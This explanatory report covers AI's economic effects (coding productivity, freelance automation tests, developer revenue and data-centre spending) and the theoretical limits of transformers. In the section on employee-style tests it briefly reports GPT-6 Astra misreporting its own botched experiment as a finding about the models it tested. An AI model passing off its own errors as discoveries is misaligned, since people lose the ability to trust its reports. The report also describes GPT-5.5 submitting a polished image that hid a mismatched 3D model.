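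The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not meeting such a target by splitting work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by about 12% in older ones, a figure not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer projects also use more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not be the cause.

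The company's monthly spending on its main AI tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. At $120 an hour, $856 buys about seven hours of an engineer's time. If the 1.46-fold estimate is right, AI accounts for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, so each extra one cost about $61 in tokens. That is cheap if the extra code is useful, but He and colleagues did not measure its value.

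Reviewers could not keep up, even though each handled about twice as many pull requests. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated AI reviews covered 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also commented less and approved more pull requests without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly, but that measure misses hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code.

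### From more code to more software

Much more code doesn't necessarily mean much more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

Developers who used all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users install).

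Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, this gives

Y = (a × X⁻³ + (1 − a) × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

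Y is the output of a stage, X is the material that reaches it, H is the human effort and a is the weight on the material. If X and H both start at 1 and have equal weights, a 180% rise in X with no change in H raises output by 24%. Even if X grew without limit, output would rise by only 26%. On these assumptions, better code generation alone would add almost nothing more, and further gains require tools that reduce the human work in later stages.

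A study of four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, found that the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. More of them fail to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the paid coding.

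### Tests on whole paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, is a more direct test of whether AI can replace paid work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work and $140,000 in fees. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

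The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, and freelancers still did better on the rest, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise came from a better set-up, in which agents could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent criticised their drafts.

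The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If Fable 5 had spent the whole budget every time, each successful project would have cost about $950, well above the median fee. The actual cost is lower because most projects finished within the budget. A client could also reduce the cost per success by giving the agent only the kinds of work it does well. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold in a year, as they have recently for a fixed level of performance, the same results would cost at most $95–190 per success.

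Finding the failures is also expensive, because an automated judge can miss them. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it to match human ratings of older models, but it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work.

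Agents did not do worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the calculation of compounding errors can't be applied directly to human hours. A job that takes a person a long time may take an agent few steps, and a short job, such as transcribing music, may need a skill the agent lacks.

Other tests resemble an employee's job more closely. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a discovery about the models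 it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these newer models also fell short of the employee standard in November 2026. But Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI staff now partly automate that task in their daily work. A company can hand over a task if a model meets all the criteria, but meeting 65% of them may save the company little, because a person still has to find and fix what the model got wrong.

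Models do better on narrower professional tests. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An analyst who can't tell which questions are in the other 37.5% still has to check every answer. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that score higher on tests of paid work to be more useful. But they warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

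### Organisations or reliability

There are two main explanations for why AI's economic effects have been smaller than the models' abilities suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give one in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change limits the pace more than the models do. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to reform such processes and object to treating them as permanent.

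*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around the motors, which took decades. The software company that He and colleagues studied fits this pattern on a shorter timescale. Even with unlimited tools and a public target, it took ten months to double its output and had to change how it reviewed code.

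The other explanation is that companies buy AI quickly once it is reliable enough, and that it became reliable enough for programming first. Some developers turned down $50 an hour rather than work without AI. Epoch AI handed chart-making to a model as soon as one could do it. Price matters too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which covers a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Fable 5.2 is too expensive for many tasks, so cheaper models might open up uses that better ones don't.

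Programming is an unusually easy place to adopt AI, however, because programs can test the results, and developers can undo changes and often choose their own tools. Hospitals and law firms have few of these advantages, so they would probably adopt equally reliable AI more slowly. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

The timing of gains could help separate the two explanations. Output should jump soon after better models appear if reliability is the limit, but rise gradually as people learn and reorganise if organisations are the limit. Demirer and colleagues found that gains followed the dates of major model releases. He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's use, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of new models. In their test, a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the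 real ones.

Both explanations probably apply, in proportions that differ by industry. Where reliability is the limit, a better model can bring in revenue soon after its release and help fund the next one. But where organisations are the limit, revenue may arrive years after the spending, and investors have to cover the gap.

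## Revenue against spending

Investors cover the gap between AI companies' spending and revenue because they expect much larger revenue later. Developers use the money to buy compute and build better models, which attract customers whose payments justify the next round of spending. In November 2026, investors bought Anthropic's shares at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its annual rate of sales, so most of that value depends on sales it has not yet made.

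This loop can fail while the technology is still improving. A better model brings in no extra money if customers can't use the improvement or a rival sells something similar for less. Revenue may also arrive after the bills are due. Because the loop depends on expectations, lenders and shareholders can withdraw even while sales are rising.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue

Developers often quote annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. A company that sold $5 billion in its latest month would report $60 billion. OpenAI calculates its figure by adding income from active subscriptions to projected customer usage, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Critics call the measure imprecise, but investors treat it as the clearest sign of demand and use it to justify spending on data centres,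 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

In October 2026, OpenAI's reported annualised revenue fell from $70 billion to $50 billion, although its sales had not fallen. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to how sales through partners such as cloud companies are counted. Anthropic uses gross counting, so if a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net counting for certain partner sales, which means it counts only its own share as revenue. The $70 billion figure came from applying Anthropic's method to OpenAI's sales.

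If the cloud company keeps $20 of the $100 and the developer's other costs are $60, the developer makes a profit of $20 under either method, but its revenue is $100 by gross counting and $80 by net counting. Profits and losses are therefore easier to compare between the two companies than revenues.

The companies' revenues, counted gross, were almost level at the end of September, at about $71 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic then reached $81 billion by 31 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), a Reuters story. OpenAI was still at about $50 billion, counted net, at the end of November, about 20% below its target. Insiders blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, its newest model, and customers who had not increased their spending. Two months is a short time, but a revenue shortfall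 like this is the first way the loop can break.

### The latest profits and losses

An operating loss is the amount by which a company's running costs, including research, exceed its revenue. An adjusted figure leaves out costs the company considers unrepresentative. The table gives third-quarter results from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, in the *Wall Street Journal*, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The *Journal*'s owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

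| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion (net) | $17 billion (gross) |
| Growth since previous quarter | about 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.57 billion (unadjusted) |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges, including $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion, so the company's adjusted figure probably leaves out about $2.6 billion of similar costs.

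OpenAI's losses are shrinking relative to its sales. Its audited 2025 accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, a loss of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the unadjusted loss was about $1.35 per dollar. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, Ed Zitron, one of the industry's harshest critics, obtained the 2025 accounts and the Financial Times verified them.

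About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, about half of OpenAI's annualised revenue. The other 1.1 billion or so users use compute without paying. OpenAI now shows advertisements in ChatGPT, which reportedly bring in $3 billion a year.

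Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the past seven. It attributed its return to a loss mainly to the donation charges and to $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals. Lower prices and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for notes convertible into shares, which became more valuable as the company did.

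### What the cloud companies spend and borrow

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so cloud companies pay much of the upfront cost. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that this was 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for such capital spending over the whole year total $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald, a consultant who also invests in start-ups, thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

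Until recently these companies could easily pay for such spending from their own business. In the first nine months of 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle had $143.5 billion left after capital spending. In the same months of 2026 they spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion, the first shortfall in data going back to 2011, according to a Reuters analysis relayed in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). The rating agency S&P Global expects these five companies and SpaceX to run short of cash in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, as 王 (2026) reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

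Borrowing covers part of the difference. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. It expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). These companies owe more than $4 trillion, including commitments that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets, such as guarantees and future leases. The Bank said these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. The Bank, whose job is to look for such dangers, also found that recent falls in technology shares had done little damage to other markets.

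Lenders already treat borrowers differently. Microsoft offered $25 billion of bonds in October and attracted about $115 billion of orders, according to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026). In the same week S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative, citing doubt about when its AI investments would earn more than they cost. S&P expects Meta to have a $71 billion shortfall in 2027, a forecast Meta disputes. Meta plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares.

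### A break-even calculation

Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on data centres. Google said that servers and networking made up about 65% of its recent technical spending and buildings the other 35%. It expects the servers to last six years and the buildings 7 to 40. The example assumes 20 years for buildings and running costs of $2.4 billion a year, in proportion to Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site. It also assumes an operating margin of 35%, close to Google Cloud's 36%. If the chips last L years, the yearly revenue needed, in billions of dollars, is

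revenue = (65/L + 35/20 + 2.4) ÷ (1 − 0.35)

A developer that rents this capacity must earn more than the rent, because it also has to pay staff and cover other costs. Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure bill in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, and at that ratio it came close to breaking even. The last column of the table uses the same ratio.

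| Chip lifetime | Yearly cost | Revenue the cloud company needs | Revenue the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $25.8 billion | $39.7 billion | $68 billion |
| 4 years | $20.4 billion | $31.4 billion | $54 billion |
| 6 years | $15.0 billion | $23.1 billion | $40 billion |
| 8 years | $12.3 billion | $18.9 billion | $32 billion |

If the chips last three years instead of six, the cloud company needs about 70% more revenue. The margin has to cover interest, tax and profit, so a company that borrowed heavily would need a larger one.

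Amazon, Google and Microsoft expect to spend about $590 billion in total in 2026. To justify that, they would need about $136 billion of extra revenue a year if their chips last six years, or about $234 billion if they last three. Their cloud revenue was about $110 billion in the third quarter, roughly $39 billion more than a year earlier, an increase equivalent to $157 billion over a full year. By this rough measure, the spending pays off if the chips last at least about five years.

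The comparison is imperfect. Amazon's spending total includes warehouses, and most of the equipment bought in 2026 has yet to bring in much revenue. Some of the extra revenue also comes from services unrelated to AI and from chips that Google sold outright.

A chip's useful life also depends on demand. If new chips become 30% more cost-effective every year, a six-year-old chip does about a fifth as much work per dollar of purchase price as a new one, and its rent should fall to match. In early 2026 demand exceeded supply and rents rose, so old chips stayed profitable. In a glut, customers would stop renting the oldest chips first, so useful lives would shorten at the same time as revenue fell short of expectations.

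### Whether AI is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay far more for assets than their future income can justify. The best-known calculation of the income needed to justify spending on AI data centres is in "AI's $600B Question" (June 2024), by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. He doubled a forecast of $150 billion for Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled the result to give the companies using the chips a 50% gross margin, which brought the total to $600 billion. He thought the industry might earn $100 billion of that, leaving a gap of $500 billion.

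Cahn's total is the income that one year's chips must earn over their lifetime, so comparing it with a single year's revenue is a mistake. Doubling the big four's 2026 capital spending in the same way gives about $1.5 trillion, or $240 billion a year over six years. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $130 billion. Sequoia owns shares in OpenAI, which gave Cahn a reason to be optimistic, but Sequoia also backs start-ups that would benefit if overbuilding made compute cheap. He expected investors in data centres to lose money but thought AI itself would be valuable.

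Zitron went further in "The Subprime AI Crisis" (2024), arguing that much of the technology industry was building on models sold below cost and that its products would fail when prices rose to cover the expense. He runs a public relations firm and sells subscriptions to a newsletter known for attacking the industry. The accounts he obtained support his claim that OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. His prediction about prices has held up less well. When providers began charging by the token in 2026, some customers capped their use, but Anthropic's sales kept growing.

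In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that the cloud companies assumed unrealistically long lives for their chips and would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Assuming too long a life lowers the cost recorded each year and so inflates current profits. Burry was betting against Nvidia's shares at the time. Much of the cost has yet to be deducted from profits. Meta, for example, had $89.5 billion of unfinished projects at the end of September, mostly data centres.

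Critics also point to circular deals, in which suppliers finance their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no user has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both the value of its shares and a customer. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that Nvidia also guarantees other companies' obligations, which has led to talk of a "Bank of Nvidia".

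When Anthropic listed its shares in November, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of stock on top of the $81 billion public sale. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and the others included AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft. Suppliers provided about a quarter of the money raised. Their $26 billion is small compared with the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

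Those commitments also make cloud companies dependent on AI developers, and this dependence is the larger of the two. Cloud companies report signed contracts as evidence of future sales, but some of their largest customers are developers that can honour those contracts only if their own revenue keeps growing. Microsoft's contracts for future commercial sales totalled $625 billion in January, of which OpenAI accounted for about 45%, and reached $677 billion in September.

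### Growth, margins and scarce capacity

Defenders of the spending point first to revenue growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, and OpenAI's almost tripled. If sales keep growing at anything like these rates, a gap of $110 billion a year would close quickly. But Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company told prospective shareholders that it did not expect comparable growth to continue. Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic is legally liable for false statements in its filing, while OpenAI's became public through people who had seen documents for investors.

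Developers make money serving customers but lose it on research. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue. Even if all of that had gone to serving customers, 42% of revenue would have been left for other costs. If serving took 40% of compute, as it did in 2025, it cost about 23% of revenue.

OpenAI's position is weaker. Its planned 2026 compute budget of $50 billion averages $12.5 billion a quarter. If half of that goes to serving users, it takes up about 63% of revenue, partly because most users don't pay.

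Even a developer with good margins on serving has to keep paying for research unless the whole industry slows down. If it stopped training new models, it would save a great deal for a few months and then lose customers to rivals. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which had put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic, told Reuters that most of the value will go to whoever is at the frontier. If he is right, companies just behind the frontier may never recover what they spend.

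Demand has also exceeded capacity. Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute because its long-term capacity wasn't ready. Microsoft spent about $45 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion, because outside suppliers delivered data centres late. Its cloud platform, Azure, still grew 48%, while Amazon's grew 39% and Google's 103%.

However, cloud revenue depends on customers' ability to keep paying. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter, so investors paid for much of the compute it rented. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so its users now cover its cloud bills. Some of those users are AI companies too. Meta, one of the largest, has been trying to use Anthropic's models less as it develops its own.

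The evidence better supports the view that some investors will lose money than the view that AI demand is an illusion. The AI100 panel's conclusion that AI does not yet cover its costs holds for OpenAI, while Anthropic comes close to breaking even. These two companies' results don't show whether the whole industry can earn back what it is spending.

### How a funding squeeze would reach research

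OpenAI and Anthropic both have large reserves to draw on if investors refuse them new money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales added about $105 billion. It must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments by September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its payments will average about $116 billion a year after September 2027. To keep revenue at 1.72 times compute spending, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, two and a half times its October rate.

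OpenAI reports more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. If all of that were cash, it would cover about three years of losses at the third quarter's adjusted rate, or 18 months if losses doubled. Investors are already more cautious. OpenAI has cut the size and target valuation of its latest funding round, which the Financial Times reported it was struggling to complete.

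A squeeze could also start with the companies that build data centres. Amazon or Microsoft could keep building without loans. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest spenders' cash from operations would have covered 97% of their capital spending if they had paid nothing to shareholders. Smaller data-centre operators depend much more on borrowing, and the Bank of England found that some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have become more selective about AI projects. Anthropic warned in its filing that if its suppliers lose financing, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

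A developer short of compute would probably keep serving its paying customers, since cutting them off would lower revenue further. It would reduce experiments first, because they take most research compute and it can postpone them without breaking a contract. It might still finish the next model on time, using ideas it had already tested, but fall behind on later models.

How soon a loss of funding slowed research would depend on which compute developers lost. Short-term contracts made up about half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill, so a developer in similar circumstances could lose that capacity within months if it ran out of cash. Cancelling new data centres would affect research later. The largest take nearly two years to go from empty land to operation, and owners have strong reasons to finish those already under way. If lenders pulled back at the end of 2026, most of the shortfall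 would therefore come in 2028, and developers would have 2027 to find other money or do more with the chips they have.

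## The transformer's limits and its alternatives

A better network design could also let developers do more with the chips they have. Some critics of the transformer argue that it has weaknesses that no amount of compute will remove. Some of their claims are theorems, some are measurements and others are guesses. Many of the claims concern how developers train and run language models, and would apply to other network designs too.

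### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Attention updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it. To do this, the network computes three shorter vectors for each token, called the query, key and value.

To update token i, the network compares its query with the key of every token j up to and including i. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives a score s(i,j) that is high when the query and the key match. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values:

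output(i) = Σⱼ w(i,j) × value(j), where w(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(i,k))

In the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it burst", a well-trained network should give "ball" a higher score than "dog" when updating the vector for "it". If "ball", "dog" and "chased" score 2, 1 and 0 and the other tokens score far lower, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The new vector for "it" then contains mostly information about the ball.

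Each layer has dozens of attention heads, which all run this procedure with their own queries, keys and values. The layer then processes each token separately. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, so it goes through this process 126 times for every token.

### The cost of long inputs

In full attention, each attention head compares every token with itself and every earlier token, so an input of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per head. A thousand tokens take about 500,000 comparisons and ten thousand take about 50 million, so ten times the text takes about a hundred times the comparisons. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to the length, so attention accounts for most of the computation only when the input is very long.

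Epoch AI measured the effect in September 2026. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The prompts told the models to reply at once with the word "OK", and Epoch AI timed how long each reply took to begin. It then fitted the formula

delay = α + βx + γx²

where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens and γ measures the quadratic part. For GPT-5.6, γ was 8.0 (Terra) and 10.4 (Sol), and both figures were clearly above zero. For Claude, the delay grew nearly in proportion to length. Sonnet 5's γ was close to zero, while Opus 5's measurements were too noisy to rule out a sizeable curve.

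The table shows the delays that the fitted curves imply. The last column extrapolates far beyond the measurements, and none of these models accepts inputs that long.

| Model | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 seconds | 14 seconds | 14 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 seconds | 23 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 seconds | 13 seconds | 2 minutes |
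| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 seconds | 23 seconds | 4 minutes |

GPT-5.6 is about as fast as Claude 5 at a million tokens, so attention's quadratic term does little harm at the lengths people can use today. It would matter a great deal for inputs ten times longer. Neither company publishes its design, but Epoch AI infers that full attention plays a much smaller part in Claude 5. OpenAI also doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's price stays the same. OpenAI seems to be reducing the quadratic term too. GPT-6 Astra still has it, but γ is 59% lower in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol.

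Models may also use long inputs less well than short ones. Suppose one relevant earlier token has an attention score of 6.9 and all the others score zero. The relevant token gets half the weight in an input of 1,000 tokens but only 0.1% in an input of a million, where it would need a score of 13.8 to get half. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call this softmax crowding and add that models get little practice with distant tokens, because few training documents are very long. The crowding comes from attention itself, although a network can learn to produce larger scores. Developers can reduce the lack of practice by training on longer documents.

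### A fixed number of layers

A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. This limits how many successive steps of calculation it can do before it answers. For example, suppose someone lines up five cups and keeps swapping pairs of them. The arrangement after each swap depends on the arrangement before it, so the obvious way to find the final order is to follow the swaps one at a time.

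Theorists have proved that a transformer that answers straight after reading can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve if each of its elements can count its inputs. Tracking the cups through any number of swaps lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most specialists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

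For inputs of a given length, a deep enough model can take a shortcut by working out the combined effect of each pair of swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20, which fits easily into 100 layers. But nobody knows a comparable shortcut for some other problems, such as working out everything that follows from a long list of if-then rules.

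A model can avoid the limit by writing down its intermediate results. It can note the arrangement of the cups after every swap and read the last note before working out the next one. The depth of the calculation then grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this helps for a problem n tokens long:

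- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of n, which is about 20 steps for a million tokens, the model gains very little.
- With about n steps, it can follow any process that has a fixed number of possible states, including the cups.
- If the number of steps can grow as a power of n, such as n² or n³, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in a time that grows as a power of n.

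*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites Li and colleagues, who showed that written reasoning lets a model with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems got longer.

Long reasoning can be very expensive, though. Merrill and Sabharwal show that n² reasoning steps are enough to tell whether a route connects two points in a network described in n tokens. For a 10,000-token description, that is 100 million reasoning tokens, which would cost $2,500 at $25 per million. An ordinary program could find the answer almost immediately, so a model that can write and run code seldom needs to reason at such length.

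The proofs show that suitable parameters exist but not that training will find them, and they assume an idealised form of attention. Evidence from actual models is nevertheless consistent with their conclusions. Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 did worse on problems that needed more successive steps, and reasoning models have improved most on mathematics and programming, which need many such steps.

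Other designs with a fixed number of layers have the same limit. In "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" (2024), Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved that state-space models, a leading alternative to attention, can also solve only problems in TC⁰ when they answer without written steps.

### Parameters that stay fixed after training

An employee gets better at a job by doing it, but a model's parameters stay fixed after its release. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction stays in that conversation's text. It helps in later conversations only if the software saves a note or the developer later trains a model on the conversation.

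Sutskever makes a well-known version of this criticism in Patel's November 2025 podcast interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. He says that people know far less than language models but keep learning throughout their lives. He expects a future superintelligence to resemble a very able 15-year-old who can learn any job, rather than a finished expert in all of them.

Machines also need much more practice than people. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 hours of supervised driving its author had to log before getting a Florida licence with the more than 200 million miles covered by Waymo's robotaxis. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Waymo kept collecting miles long after its cars could drive, and a teenager already understands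 roads and moving objects from years of seeing them.

No one has proved that a transformer can't keep learning, and developers can update its parameters at any time. They keep the parameters fixed partly because new training tends to overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and because they would have to test each changed model again. Giving each customer separate parameters would also make tokens more expensive, because providers could no longer batch different customers' requests. Frequent updates do work for narrow tasks such as Cursor's autocomplete.

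Saved notes and long inputs may substitute well enough for learning on the job. Someone who wrote 10,000 tokens of notes every working day would have about 2.5 million tokens after a year. By Epoch AI's fitted curves, Sonnet 5 would need 33 seconds to read them and GPT-5.6 Terra 65 seconds, if they accepted inputs that long. Nobody has shown whether a model with such notes improves the way an experienced employee does, so the claim that fixed parameters will block progress is a conjecture.

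### False statements

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They explain the errors by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the second task in a rough way, by treating a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

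generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ

Plausible false statements about birthdays far outnumber true ones, since every true date has 364 false alternatives. After pretraining, a model's probabilities normally differ little from real frequencies. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce many false ones.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once matters because it can be used to estimate how many never appear. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a simpler version of this result.

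The theorem applies to models pretrained to match their training text, whatever their architecture. It doesn't cover a model that has learned in post-training to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. They recommend changing the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding a few tests for hallucination would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

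Some errors do come from the transformer's usual set-up. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts when asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

Mohsin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that no computer program can avoid false statements altogether. Their proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the "truth" so that it contradicts model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong somewhere, but only about a truth constructed to contradict it. They also point out that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop running. This famous theorem applies to every computer system,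 so it gives no reason to prefer a different design to the transformer.

### The critics' case

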